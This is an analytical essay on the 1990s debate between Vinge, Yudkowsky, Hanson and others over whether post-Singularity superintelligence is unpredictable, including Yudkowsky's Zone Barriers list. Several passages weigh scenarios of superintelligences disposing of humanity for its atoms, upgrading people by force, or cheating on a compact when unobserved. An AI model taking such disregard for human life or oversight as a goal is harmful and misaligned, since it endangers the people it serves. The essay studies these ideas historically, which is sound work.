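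Hanson suggested an answer in his comment for the 1998 collection. Vinge had also compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people, and Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans are already general in this sense. If that is the difference that matters, a person could follow an explanation of a greater mind, at least in outline, and the goldfish analogy fails unless there is another such threshold above the human level.

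Vinge admitted in his replies that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would decide using vast amounts of information that other parts of the system had sorted outside its awareness, so it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. On 7 September Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he didn't mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked to use the word.

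Another reason Vinge expected the later world to be strange was that superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, so a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. He argued that human ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels such as speech. People make the same assumption when they predict each other by asking what someone wants or believes. If two minds merge for an afternoon and then separate into five, those questions no longer have a fixed subject.

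This is better than the dog example because it identifies a habit of thought and a technology that would make that habit useless, but it rules out only one way of predicting. Vinge proposed others in a short essay that he wrote for a science-fiction convention in 1996 and attached to his 1998 replies. He thought a network of superhuman minds might work similarly to bacteria or corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across a wide range of types, so a useful solution can outlast the strain in which it arose. Corporations merge, split up and take over their failed rivals' knowledge.

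In a post of 13 September that Finney and colleagues include, Sullivan used the comparison with companies to argue against the idea of an incomprehensible future. He argued that if a firm is a superhuman mind, people have long lived among such minds. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he argued that a chief executive acts on more prior processing than any individual could do. He thought direct links between brains would transform the lives of individuals, but the process above the level of the individual would be the one the West already has.

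The argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of analogy. A dog cannot understand human science, but people regularly forecast what companies will do, often badly, without knowing what every employee thinks.

### Minds that find more things obvious

In "Staring" Yudkowsky tried to describe how a smarter mind would differ in kind. He measured smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious once it is pointed out, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. His Perceptual Transcend would shift all of these at once. The new mind would take in difficult ideas the way a person sees a whole picture, without working through them patch by patch, and then use them as building blocks for ideas that no human could comprehend.

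*Singularity Analysis* gives more concrete examples. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to people trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex, which lets people see shapes directly. He imagined an AI with a "codic cortex" that would perceive code just as directly and no longer need a programming language. He also argued that a mind that perceives finer detail could outdo the combined experience of six billion people. For example, the people might know a trillion words between them, while the AI had heard only a hundred but had worked out the concept of a letter.

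Sullivan had objected to the Perceptual Transcend on the list, and Hanson used his post as one of the formal comments. Sullivan borrowed a picture from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square represents all truths and a branching tree inside it represents those that a step-by-step procedure can reach. He let the tree stand for human knowledge and imagined a Power, Vinge's fictional name for a superintelligent being, that found every branch obvious from birth. It would quickly explore several more layers of branches, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time might be able to follow it there. Sullivan proposed that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

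The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's example of the letters. Noticing that words are made of letters may take a remarkable mind, but anyone who has noticed it can teach it to a child. The example shows that a smarter mind could invent more, but not that people couldn't understand the invention afterwards, which was the point in dispute.

### A machine with 10^18 states

Sullivan's confidence rested on a result from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table of rules. Some Turing machine can carry out any computation that a computer can, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the table by hand. If a superhuman mind is a computation, a person could in principle work through it. *Singularity Analysis* concedes on Sullivan's behalf that the person would die of old age a billion times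 over, but he regarded this as a limit on time, not on understanding. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message that is probably also his, argues similarly that a detailed understanding of such a mind would still be understanding, even if it might be out of date when it arrived.

Yudkowsky called this a clearly stated mathematical theory that was "flat wrong". His reply is the main part of what he named the complexity barrier:

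1. Take a computation whose output cannot come from any Turing machine with fewer than 10^18 states, a quintillion.
2. The human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells.
3. With unlimited paper and time, a person could carry out every step of this computation.
4. The behaviour of the whole involves 10^18 states, and the brain has no room to represent it.
5. The person would therefore grasp only tiny local pieces, and would understand the program no better than silicon atoms understand the chip they belong to.

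States and synapses are different kinds of thing, but measuring both sides in bits makes the comparison more exact. Let *k* be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the output. A Turing machine can always be built to write those *k* bits on its tape, using one state for each bit, and then run them with a fixed general-purpose routine of *c* states, for a total of *k* + *c* states. Since no machine with fewer than 10^18 states can produce the output, *k* must be at least 10^18 − *c*. Because *c* is tiny by comparison, the shortest program is about 10^18 bits or longer. To hold it, each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would have to store 10,000 bits, far more than the handful that neuroscientists usually estimate.

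This proves that some computable things have no complete description that fits into one human head. If understanding something means holding a complete description of it, Sullivan's thesis is false. But Sullivan had already granted in his comment that there could be ideas people "don't have the memory to hold the parts of". He compared this with the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, a factor of about 4,000, which is not far from the 10,000 in Yudkowsky's example. They largely agreed about the gap but disagreed about whether to call it a "qualitative difference", a phrase Sullivan reserved for something like the gap between any computer and a wristwatch.

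The proof also applies to much more than superhuman minds. Nobody can hold a complete description of another person's brain, because it is about as large as their own, which they need for other things. People still understand each other fairly well by using short summaries, such as that someone is hungry or proud. Yudkowsky wrote that if he simulated all of a reader's neurons by hand, he would probably never catch a glimpse of the reader's high-level thoughts. That is true, but he could learn about those thoughts by asking the reader.

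The length of a description also does not show how hard something is to understand. A record of 10^18 coin tosses has no shorter complete description either, yet little about it is worth knowing except that about half came up heads. Hanson held that groups can understand and manage things that no individual can, which suggests a further limit. Ten thousand brains would have room for the 10^18 bits. Yudkowsky could answer that ten thousand people who each hold one piece are in the same position as the silicon atoms.

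Yudkowsky doubted that the real Singularity would involve quintillion-state information, and put more weight on a claim about short programs than on the enormous machine. A programmer who wants the most computing from the least code replaces every repeated pattern with a smaller piece of code until no repetition is left. Readers use those patterns to find their way around a program, so the code becomes harder to read as it gets more compact. He distinguished between representing a program, noticing facts about it, understanding those facts and inventing the program. A person might be able to memorise a short program written by a posthuman and still find the facts about it too large to think about. Yudkowsky suggested that a model with only a few dozen parts could be too complex for the brain to handle if the parts interacted in enough ways.

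Short programs can be very hard to understand. One Turing machine with only five states and ten rules runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Researchers found it in 1989, but it took until 2024 for a large collaboration to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The group's success, with a lot of help from computers, is also evidence for Sullivan's view. Yudkowsky gave no way to measure how densely the parts of a program interact, and no figure for how much density people can cope with. His argument about density is a conjecture about human psychology, though it is more relevant than his provable argument, which is about a machine that he doubted would matter.

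### Removing the foundations

The simplicity barrier is the older of Yudkowsky's two arguments. He had already given its core in his formal comment for Hanson, often in the same words. He argued that, regardless of brain size, even a simple future could be impossible to foresee if people reasoned about it from facts that no longer held.

He thought that people nearly always imagine the future by altering the present. They change one thing, such as how smart somebody is, and fill in the rest with their usual assumptions. Those assumptions summarise what people have observed, and what they have observed is the result of long chains of causes. Yudkowsky traced the chains back to evolution, large-scale physics and game theory, the study of how agents act when the outcome also depends on what others do. He expected superintelligence to remove all of them:

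- **Evolution.** Natural selection sometimes beats intelligent design, he wrote, but it wouldn't beat superintelligent design. Traits that exist because they helped some ancestor to survive and reproduce would lose their reason to exist.
- **Large-scale physics.** A basketball in flight uses septillions of particles, each capable of quantum computing, to work out one simple curve. A superintelligence could simulate the ball and use almost all of that capacity for something else.
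- **Game theory.** Most of the emotions that don't serve survival directly, and almost all of human society, come from dealing with rivals and allies. Superintelligences might not compete at all. If they did, their methods would be either too simple to need any thought or too complex to look like society.

The expectation that parents will still look after their children rests on evolution, and the expectation that owners will still guard their property rests on competition for scarce things. Without evolution and scarcity, there is no reason to expect either. Yudkowsky thought that even a small change to such foundations would have growing effects, until it altered everyday life as much as removing them completely.

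Yudkowsky argued that an early invention would survive the Singularity only if a superintelligence would have invented it anyway. Programmers keep old code in a new version of a program, he said, because they are short of time and patience, and he had thrown out whole programs himself after a good enough insight. A superintelligence doesn't get bored and can rebuild everything from scratch, so it wouldn't need to keep parts of the old world. He turned this into a test, which was that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity must be able to explain the argument to a blank-slate AI, one that starts without any human assumptions.

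The test is useful, but it makes "barrier" a less fitting name, because an argument that passes it is a legitimate forecast. On page 47, Vinge had called for new models, and Yudkowsky here describes the standard that such a model would have to meet. He also reasons this way himself in the basketball passage, where he uses physics and the assumption that a superintelligence dislikes waste to predict what will happen to ordinary matter.

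That assumption creates a problem elsewhere in *Singularity Analysis*. In the section on the simplicity barrier, Yudkowsky lists large-scale physics among the foundations that "will definitely be eliminated". But in the previous section, on what superintelligences might want, he leaves open whether they would care about efficiency at all. If they don't, they have no reason to replace the basketball.

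Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who also commented for Hanson, had nearly the opposite view of what would last. He thought it possible that none of the complex lessons of history would be a guide after the middle of the twenty-first century, except perhaps the rules of game theory and the laws of physics. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in his comment that we can infer something about any future technology from such laws. Relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, whoever tries to build it. Yudkowsky's argument does not affect these limits because he discards only *macroscopic* physics. He mostly discards human expectations that come from everyday life, though those are the ones people care about most.

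### Insects and horizons

Hal Finney argued that even if we cannot understand posthumans, it does not follow that we cannot predict them. People often said that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and concluded that studying posthumans was hopeless. Finney (1998) pointed out that insects probably understand nothing in our sense, so the comparison should be based on something they do have, which is a working model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly, for example, finds flowers, avoids predators and responds to hunger.

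Finney thought this model coped with humans reasonably well, compared with how it coped with the rest of the insect's world. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people, often to people's detriment, without knowing anything about human thought. He concluded that humans might likewise be able to make some simple inferences about posthumans. Hanson called it "a nice analysis".

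Finney's examples are a little too favourable. He picked insects that have done well, and an insect species that human farming wiped out would have suggested a different conclusion. The butterfly's caution also evolved over a very long time, as careless butterflies left fewer descendants, and people have no such history with superintelligences. Still, he claimed only that some predictions are possible, and a few successes are enough to show that.

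In the July discussion, Eugene Leitl used insects to make a different point, writing to Sullivan that they perceive and represent infinitely more than viroids, which are infectious pieces of genetic material simpler than any virus. He thought it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could surpass humans by a similar amount. Finney could accept this without changing his conclusion, because a butterfly's caution works no matter how much smarter the human is.

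Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued in a 16 September post reproduced by Finney and colleagues that the limit would move. He described the singularity as the horizon of a person's own view of the future. Technology speeds up change, he said, which brings the horizon closer, but it also makes people more intelligent, so they can see further. Each generation would regard itself as merely human and expect the incomprehensible part to come later. "It will NEVER be reached", he wrote. As evidence, he claimed that some people already found internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible.

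Lorrey's evidence is weak because he described differences in experience rather than in mental capacity. Anyone who grows up with the internet can learn to use it, wherever their parents came from, but a chimpanzee raised in the same house cannot learn to program. Vinge's answer three days later relied on the same distinction. Human minds had been flexible enough to absorb earlier technical changes, but he expected this one to be too large for them.

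He doubted that the same observer would still be there to see the horizon move, partly because of distributed computer systems, in which processes constantly start, split and end. If some of those processes were as capable as a person, it would be hard to describe what happened as "us" moving on to better things.

Vinge thought the self would lose its boundaries. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by arguing that the self would lose its reasons for staying the same. He expected someone to ask why people would reprogram themselves so thoroughly that their personalities disappeared. He answered that only fear of change holds them back, and that this fear wouldn't survive an increase in intelligence, since hope and fear make little sense to a mind that knows the probability of every statement. Once the fears had gone, the person would rebuild the self from the ground up.

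Lorrey's argument does not refute the unpredictability claim for people as they are now. Yudkowsky limited his conclusion to "current-human-level intelligence", so an improved observer is not a counterexample. The argument is also little help to anyone who wants a prediction before being improved, or who is never improved.

### Hidden thoughts and visible effects

Yudkowsky largely accepted Finney's distinction between a mind's inner life and its behaviour. After arguing for the complexity barrier, he asked whether the behaviour humans could observe would also be too dense to follow, or would obey "a few simple rules that anyone can understand". He said he might even bet on the simple rules.

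His reason was that humanity's fate seemed to depend on a few yes-or-no questions. On 8 September Yudkowsky answered Finney's insect argument by saying there were only three real questions about what superintelligences would want. *Singularity Analysis* lists them as whether superintelligences still need to economise on matter and power, whether they consider humans valuable, and if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they need atoms and don't value people, everyone dies. If they do value people, they either force humans to become superintelligences too or let them carry on until they choose to upgrade.

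A mind that needs 10^18 bits to describe could therefore have an effect on humanity that needs only three. Unknowable thoughts don't imply unknowable effects. But a short answer can still be hard to find. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, said that these arguments changed monthly, and concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. Mitchell Porter made fun of this situation in the list debate, announcing that he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin to discover what would happen at the Singularity.

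Predicting which of a few possible outcomes will happen requires knowing what the mind is trying to do. A weak chess player facing the computer Deep Blue can't follow its search or predict its next move, but he can predict that he will lose, because he knows that the machine plays to win and plays well. Vinge made a prediction of this kind in his replies, where he recalled suggesting that any goal humans can state, and whose success they can measure, might be attainable after the Singularity. He agreed with Nielsen that there are exceptions, but his suggestion was about results, and he didn't claim to know the methods.

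Vinge and Yudkowsky were therefore in a worse position than the chess player, mainly because they didn't know the smarter mind's goal. Bostrom thought that the makers of a superintelligence could choose its values, and that much of the later world would then be predictable. Yudkowsky couldn't make predictions this way because he thought that goals given by humans would almost certainly not last. His uncertainty about effects comes from that view of goals, and neither of his barriers establishes it.

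The end of *Singularity Analysis* briefly reflects the difference. Yudkowsky concluded that the Singularity is beyond present comprehension in its "internal processes if not necessarily the external goals", and only if it is efficient or deals with problems that need that much intelligence. He said that this was a lot of caveats and that he thought all of them improbable. He then repeated the conclusion without them, writing, "The Singularity is beyond our comprehension."

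### The parody and the formal comment

Yudkowsky nevertheless told Hanson that his conception of the Singularity was "recognizably an instance of Vinge's concept", with unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence and changes in the basic rules. He was most open about the differences in his joking, mock-biblical summary of the 1998 debate, which Finney and colleagues also include.

In the parody, the Singularity reveals itself to one thinker after another, and each describes it in the terms of his profession. Vinge, "a mathematician", calls it "self-referential, and thus unknowable". Hanson, an economist, concludes that it breaks the laws of economics and must therefore proceed at a fast but knowable pace. Yudkowsky, "a cognitive engineer", declares that intelligence is the source of all power and "the breaker of rules, the wild magic". He says the Singularity will tear down the foundations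 of the world.

In Yudkowsky's parody, the mathematician (Vinge) and the engineer (Yudkowsky) both expect the old rules to fail, but for different reasons. The mathematician's reason is logical, because a forecast of the Singularity has to cover minds that can forecast better than the forecaster. The engineer expects the rules to fail because something becomes powerful enough to replace what they rest on, which is the simplicity barrier in biblical language. The word "unknowable" appears in Vinge's verse but not in Yudkowsky's. A parody is limited evidence of either man's views, and "self-referential" is Yudkowsky's word for Vinge's reasoning, not one that Vinge stressed in 1993. Yudkowsky also satirised himself, writing that everyone knew the Singularity "after their own prejudices" and nobody knew the whole truth.

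Yudkowsky's formal comment, at the end of Hanson's collection, is much less modest. He opens by warning readers that his first allegiance is to the Singularity and not to humanity. He then states three "facts", by which he meant something like informed guesses, though he said English had no better word. They are that the Singularity happens to every intelligent race that doesn't destroy itself first, that it is rapid and complete once an AI can improve itself, and that it leaves little of life as people know it, for the reasons he later called the simplicity barrier. He wrote that "our world is too deeply grounded in stupidity to survive superintelligence".

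Yudkowsky answered the question of what life will be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet he answered part of it fairly specifically in the same comment, imagining the last sunrise before the Earth and the Sun are "reshaped into computing elements". He also wrote that he couldn't model the Singularity but was sure enough that its probable moral value far outweighed humanity's. He said Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was exactly his own guess. He also mentioned an earlier ending to the comment, which traced his changing attitudes from the moment he read *True Names* and which he had cut in favour of a technical note on AI goals.

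Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment, and that knowing this bias should make him careful in judging its conclusions. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined these two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the combination is sometimes true, and that people would have to watch events and compare them with the scenarios they had imagined. He attached his convention essay on bacteria and corporations, which he thought had some of Yudkowsky's optimism. In it he expected evolution and competition to continue among superhuman minds in a gentler form, with the losers still taking part, whereas Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to end evolution and perhaps competition too.

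## What Vinge's novels supplied

Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge's commentary on a short story, but much of the special vocabulary in his early writing comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Vinge expected the Singularity soon and thought people could not imagine the world after it, which left him with no far future to write about. He got around this problem one way in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and another way in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Yudkowsky later collected such solutions, from Vinge and other writers, into a list of ways that humans might coexist with superintelligence.

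### Keeping the Singularity offstage

The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* miss the event. They sat out the twenty-third century in bobbles, spherical fields inside which no time passes, and came out to find the Earth empty. About three hundred of them gather some fifty million years in the future and argue about what happened to everybody else. Some think humanity turned into something greater, others suspect aliens or a war, and Vinge doesn't settle the question. The characters who left last know the most, but even they can only describe how fast things were changing when they left.

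This leaves the unpredictability claim untouched, because Vinge never has to show a superhuman mind. It also leaves him with an almost empty planet, so he needed another device to write about a crowded galaxy. He had already tried one in "The Blabber", a story that SF Encyclopedia lists in his 1988 collection *Threats ... and Other Promises*. He used the same setting for *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In it, how well anything can think depends on its distance from the centre of the galaxy. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, lists four Zones, and Reactor's *The Net of a Million Lies* (2009) explains the limits in the middle two:

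- In the Unthinking Depths, near the core, no intelligence is possible.
- In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, nobody can build a true AI or travel faster than light.
- In the Beyond, both are possible, but nothing that requires more than human-level intelligence.
- In the Transcend, at the outer edge, superintelligent beings called Powers can exist.

According to TV Tropes, Vinge made the Singularity a boundary in space instead of time. Characters can live next to it without history having ended for them. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* argues that this let Vinge write fairly traditional space opera without feeling like a "retrofuturist".

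In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where superhuman intelligence is impossible. Vinge invented this law of nature to set aside a conclusion he believed, not as a forecast. A year after the novel came out, he told the NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

The plot begins when researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, explore an archive that *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) describes as long-lost and just outside the Beyond. They wake the Blight, a hostile Power that had been dormant for billions of years. It takes over whole populations and uses them as instruments, kills another Power called Old One, and pushes deep into the Beyond, where Powers seldom interfere. A few people escape with Countermeasure, which also came from the archive. Countermeasure finally makes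 the Slow Zone surge outward over the Blight's territory, so that no mind there can work at the Blight's level. The surge also ruins a great many civilisations.

The human characters never follow a Power's thoughts. They see its messages, its gifts and its human agent, Pham Nuwen, whom Old One revived to serve in that role. But they know some regularities, for instance that most Powers stop communicating with lesser beings within about ten years. They are much like Hal Finney's insects, with a few useful rules and no understanding of why the rules hold. The novel is therefore closer to Vinge's cautious claim of 1998 than to the black hole comparison in his *Omni* column.

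### Powers and the Transcend in Yudkowsky's texts

Yudkowsky used none of this vocabulary when he announced "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996. It appears two weeks later, in the passage about the "Perceptual Transcend" that he copied to the list on 3 December. By 7 September 1998 he was using it routinely. That day he recalled having been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he would be "upgraded to a Power".

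Yudkowsky was still using Vinge's words after that. In *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, a post from November 1999, he wrote that group minds, human-level AIs, people with computer implants and genetically engineered geniuses all counted as "us". He said their basic style of thought was much the same and they would share one fate "when the Powers show up". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) headed a section "Transcend". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to say what supporters of the Singularity had in common, and mentioned a personal philosophy "imported from the Transcend". The surviving copy is a revision from April 2001, so individual phrases may be a year newer than the original.

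In the novel, a Power is a being that lives in a particular region, whereas in Yudkowsky's texts it is a level of ability that anyone might reach from anywhere. He sometimes placed it above ordinary superintelligence, as when he asked in the *Principles* whether enhancement stops "at superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond". His 1999 grouping also resembles Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. This resemblance goes beyond vocabulary, but Vinge made the distinction in his 1993 essay, and the novel doesn't depend on it.

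"Transcend" changed more than "Power" did. Yudkowsky used it in *Singularity Analysis* for a threshold in the growth of an AI that rewrites its own code. He related three quantities. *Power*, with a small p, is raw computing capacity, *efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets out of that capacity, and *intelligence* is what the program uses to improve its efficiency. The argument runs in a loop:

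1. The AI gains a little intelligence.
2. It uses this to make its own code more efficient.
3. The more efficient code gives it a further gain in intelligence.

If the gains keep shrinking, the process dies out and the AI has reached a bottleneck. The *Transcend Point* is where each gain produces another large enough to keep the process going.

He described this threshold in words, but a simple model can illustrate it. Suppose each added unit of intelligence leads to *k* further units. One initial unit then grows to 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. The AI ends up with two units if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A small change in *k* near 1 therefore changes the outcome greatly, which is why he expected a long stall followed by a sudden rise. He guessed that the Transcend Point would come when the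 AI understood its own architecture, because it could then design new abilities instead of only tuning old ones.

He distinguished this from the *Singularity Point*, where the AI also improves its hardware. The process might then go on forever, reach infinity in finite time or stop somewhere unimaginably far above human intelligence. He proposed calling the threshold an "Inflexion Point" instead if the process stopped any earlier.

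None of this reasoning comes from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the novel, a mind can become a Power only in the right part of the galaxy, and a better program won't help it in the Slow Zone. Yudkowsky's threshold depends on the program rather than its location. The idea of feedback behind this threshold comes from I. J. Good, and the analysis of bottlenecks seems to be Yudkowsky's own.

Yudkowsky valued *A Fire Upon the Deep* for how it made him feel about superintelligence, and the older *True Names and Other Dangers* for its argument. In the *Principles* he quoted the passage from page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers* as the heart of the Singularity for him. He added that *A Fire Upon the Deep* "flashes future shock", the disorientation people feel at too much change, but that *True Names* "carries the deep magic".

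### From a plot device to a list

"Zone Barrier" is the only borrowed term that Yudkowsky turned into a method. In *SITE: Singularity Analysis*, posted on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) announced his new page and described part of it as a "canonical list of shields from the Singularity", written in response to Vinge and Michael Nielsen. Five minutes later he posted the list itself in *List of Zone Barriers* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He hoped science-fiction authors would find it useful, "since the Barrier determines the world", and invited people to point out any barriers he had missed.

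The posted list has fourteen entries. The surviving copy of *Singularity Analysis* has sixteen, so he must have kept revising it. The section on the complexity and simplicity barriers, called "Unknowability" in the announcement, is called "Unpredictability" in that copy.

In each entry, Yudkowsky describes a mechanism and rates its plausibility, and in most he also names a work of fiction in which the resulting world appears. The table sorts the sixteen entries by mechanism, which he did not do.

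| What lets humans go on existing | Entries, with his ratings |
|---|---|
| Superintelligences leave, or prefer to live elsewhere | Leakage (moderate probability); The Embrace of Tides (slightly plausible) |
| They stop acting, or choose not to interfere | Life is meaningless (moderate probability); In silence and quiet (not plausible) |
| They have a reason to preserve people | The Mortal/Singularity Compact (low probability); The Archive (low probability); Weird motivations (very slightly plausible); The best of all worlds (not plausible) |
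| Something limits intelligence | Bottlenecks (slightly plausible); Zones of Thought (not plausible); Basic upper limit (not plausible) |
| Someone else prevents the Singularity | The simulation (slightly plausible); Conflicts between Powers (very slightly plausible) |
| Humans control the pace | Synchronization; The Pause (both very slightly plausible, and only in the later copy) |
| People outlive their bodies | Lost souls (very slightly plausible) |

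He expected some readers to wince at "Lost souls", in which superintelligences use people for spare atoms but the people's immortal souls survive. He included it anyway, which shows that he was aiming for completeness.

**Leakage** is one of Yudkowsky's two leading possibilities. In this scenario, our universe is a poor place for superintelligences and easy for them to escape, so each one departs soon after it appears, perhaps leaving a few artefacts, and humanity keeps its world. Yudkowsky gives *Marooned in Realtime* as the result, "possibly with some interesting toys added". The match is loose because nearly all of humanity disappears in Vinge's novel and nobody learns where it went, whereas in Leakage only the superintelligences leave, and they have a motive.

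Leakage would also help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a universe old enough for some to have spread across it. But it would have to apply to every superintelligence that any species creates, because a single one that stayed and expanded would be visible. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could no longer think of any outcome for an intelligent species that was consistent with seeing no sign of aliens. He didn't mention Leakage there, though it looks like an obvious candidate.

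The Mortal/Singularity Compact is an argument from game theory that Yudkowsky rated "low probability". In this argument, every superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it, because about one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before deciding whether to create its own. If superintelligences want more Singularities, they have a reason to keep a good record. The trade breaks even when a superintelligence values one additional Singularity as highly as everything it owns.

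A quintillionth of the Sun is about two billion tonnes. If computing capacity is proportional to mass, that would give each of the six billion people then alive some 330 kilograms of computing matter, far more than the 1.4 kilograms of a human brain. Yudkowsky compared the result to *Permutation City*, Greg Egan's novel about people who live as software.

The Compact's weak point is the superintelligence's motive for keeping it. By the time the superintelligence has to do its part, its creators have already done theirs, so it gains nothing from them by following through. It would keep the Compact only if it cared about Singularities elsewhere and couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, since it could cheat safely if no one was.

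The list takes its name from the entry "Zones of Thought", which Yudkowsky rated "not plausible". He called the Zones Vinge's "ad-hoc method of putting mortals and Powers in the same story" and admired the audacity of simply decreeing them. For fun, he invented an explanation in which "Cloud People" at the centre of the galaxy use up the substance of thought, which he named eganite, presumably after Egan. In this account, the Zones are the body of a single superintelligence. Its most intelligent part is in the Unthinking Depths, where no eganite is left for anyone else. He saw no way for this to happen outside science fiction.

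So Yudkowsky took up Vinge's question but rejected his answer. He also wasn't very interested in the stories that the Zones made possible. SF Encyclopedia counts the Tines, doglike aliens whose packs each form one mind, among the novel's most interesting aliens, but Yudkowsky found them boring compared with the Transcendents.

Damien Sullivan used the same device to support the opposite conclusion, that much of the Singularity had already happened. In his post of 13 September, which Finney and colleagues include, he noted that civilisations in the High Beyond export goods that those below cannot make, even when they understand them. He then described the West's trade with the rest of the world in almost the same words. He wrote that literacy, reliable contracts and a working price system do in reality what "authorial magic" does in the novel.

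"Bottlenecks" restates an objection by the philosopher Max More, who accepted in Hanson's collection that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly lead to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky strengthened the objection by observing that all humans operate at roughly the same level, which might be where every kind of mind gets stuck. He answered that the human level is poor evidence about self-improving programs, because a person's brain is wired by genes and a growth process far simpler than human thought, not by the person.

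The answer is reasonable, and he still conceded twice that More could be right. But in the list he described the same possibility as "improbability verging on blasphemy", and complained that the mildly superhuman characters it leads to are no smarter than the hero of an old space opera. He was especially annoyed when novelists used it to finish a book that could have ended in a Singularity. He was reviewing fiction and rating probabilities at once, but a future that makes a disappointing story can still happen.

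### Scenarios without probabilities

He attached no numbers to the ratings and gave no method for arriving at them. His comment that some readers might upgrade the simulation from "slightly plausible" to "low probability" does show that the second label ranks higher. Elsewhere, his labels don't match his text. For example, he rated Weird motivations "very slightly plausible" and then called it "totally improbable".

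Collecting the entries from novels also skewed his list toward coexistence. Novelists need human characters who can affect events, so they invent worlds in which superintelligence leaves room for them. They have much less use for a world in which everyone dies at the start. The length of the list therefore shows only how inventive the novelists were. Sixteen routes to coexistence could together be less likely than the single outcome in which superintelligences take the atoms.

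Fiction can supply counterexamples. Anyone who argues that superintelligence *must* end the human world has to rule out Leakage, the Compact and the rest, and a long list makes it harder to overlook one. That seems to be the best use of the Zone Barriers, and it requires only that each mechanism be possible, not that any of the novels be realistic.

Occasionally a story also implies something that people can check. Pham Nuwen asks about the Powers, "Do the big boys have wars?", and Yudkowsky put the question at the head of his entry "Conflicts between Powers". He imagined rival superintelligences that each want Earth to develop in their own way. Spoiling an effort is easier than making one, so they cancel each other out. They would find it easiest to prevent the rare events that change the course of history, so Earth would have no lucky breaks and no geniuses, but also no Hitlers and no nuclear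 wars. Technology would advance slowly until the Singularity became inevitable anyway.

Earth has had both Einstein and Hitler, which counts against the scenario. Yudkowsky knew this, because he had invented the setting for a story in which the exception draws Earth into a cosmic battle. The entry still does more than most of the others, because he derived a visible consequence from the mechanism instead of only naming a novel.

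Yudkowsky had claimed that the Singularity is beyond comprehension and dismissed questions about life afterwards, yet his list sorts the possible answers. He reconciled the two by limiting what he thought was incomprehensible. When he argued that all the foundations of human life would disappear, he noted that he meant how things look "from inside the Singularity, so Zone Barriers are irrelevant". Behind a barrier, people might carry on in ways that a novelist could describe, while the minds on the other side remained unforeseeable. Vinge's galaxy is divided in the same way, and the reader always stays on the human side.

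### The missing Blight

Yudkowsky later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, but his texts from this period don't support tracing those warnings to the Blight. The link seems plausible because the Blight's story resembles such a warning. In the novel, overconfident researchers switch on a hostile mind that they don't understand and cannot contain.

Yudkowsky knew the story well, and both versions of the Zone Barriers list mention the Blight, but only in the joke about eganite. There he treats the Blight as a puzzle in fictional physics, explaining that it must have been stealing eganite in order to kill Old One and reach into the Beyond.

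When Yudkowsky discussed real danger, he described something different from Vinge's Blight. In his post of 7 September 1998, he wrote that he no longer believed people would have to threaten the Powers to be erased, and that "simple efficiency may require it". He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but thought they might have a better use for human atoms. The Blight is neither ethical nor indifferent to people, and it exists because somebody was careless. His post mentions neither the Blight nor carelessness.

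The entry "Weird motivations" comes closest to the novel's warning. Yudkowsky allowed there that a superintelligence might end up with arbitrary goals, "perhaps even goals programmed into them by humans", and he called the attempt to program them incredibly dangerous. But he thought the danger came from people trying to impose goals, not from their neglecting to. The entry was the last on the list, and he didn't credit the novel for it.

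In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence is almost the opposite of the one in the novel's opening chapters. He expected somebody to create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and wanted the superintelligence to come first. Intelligence can have a conscience, he wrote, so "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". He said he had seen arguments that a transhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity, and he mentioned them as an example of how people who love one technology hate another. His own candidate for catastrophe was a war fought with nanotechnology.

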